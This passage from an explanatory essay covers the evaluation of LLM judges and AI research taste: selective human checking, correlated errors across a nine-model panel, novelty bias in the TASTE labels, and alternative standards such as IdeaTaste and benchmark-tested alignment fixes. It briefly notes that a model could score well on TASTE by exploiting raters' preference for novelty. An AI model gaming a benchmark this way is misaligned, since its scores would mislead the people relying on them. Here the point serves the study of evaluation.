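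A team may prefer to send people the pairs on which the judge is least reliable, and *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this. The procedure starts from a small set of judgements that people have checked and trains a network to predict whether the judge agrees with people on each remaining pair. It adjusts uncertain predictions towards those for similar pairs, asks people about pairs that are still unresolved, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The convergence proofs concern whether the estimates settle, but the estimates could settle on a wrong answer if the judge is unreliable in an area that nobody checked.

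Selective checking also makes the simple formula above invalid, because the checked pairs are no longer a random sample. The team can correct for this by giving every pair some known chance of selection and weighting each checked pair by one over that chance, as importance sampling does with patients.

### Nine judges with two votes

If nine independent judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 73% of the time, not far below the estimate for human researchers. Kohli tested whether the judges on real panels are close to independent. Nine models from seven families judged items from three datasets, deciding, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each dataset had 1,000 items with labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

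On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes by the formula for correlated judges. Five judges provide 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and their unanimous answers were right 91% of the time.

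On this dataset the best single judge scored 71.8%, and on the other two it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires human labels. The average judge scored about 67.5%, so the panel was still better than a judge picked at random. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, though Kohli attributes only 7% of the gap to shared difficulty. Nobody has published the same calculation for TASTE.

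### Is expert opinion the right standard?

The value of a safety proposal may take years to become clear, and some proposals concern AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can give opinions now, but in *TASTE* they spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. A reader of the LessWrong version objected in a comment that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources for a "considered opinion".

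The labels may also reflect the researchers' shared taste. When Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals on novelty, tractability and importance, they found that the researchers tended to prefer proposals the models rated as more novel and less tractable. The models' importance ratings were only weakly related to the labels. The correlation with novelty was strongest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.51. By a rough calculation, choosing whichever proposal that model rated more novel would match about 70% of the labels, compared with 55% for its actual verdicts. Because this pattern was found in these 92 pairs, confirming it would require new ones. If it is confirmed, a model could do well on TASTE by learning that researchers like novelty, whether or not novel proposals lead to better results.

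Other standards have their own biases. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses the rate at which papers gain citations, a metric its authors call flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives AI agents a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compares their proposals with what the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches it would pursue. This standard doesn't depend on a few raters, but a good idea gets no credit if the field overlooks it.

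Proposals don't have to be judged by opinion when their results can be measured quickly. In Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, AI agents propose ways to fix one known failure at a time, and each fix is tested on a benchmark. This approach works only for failures that people can already measure, and the benchmark is itself a proxy reward.

For slower research, a funder could record reviewers' scores now and compare them with results later. But results exist only for proposals that somebody carried out, and those are mostly the ones reviewers liked. To test whether the scores predict results, the funder would also have to fund some low-scoring proposals, preferably chosen at random.
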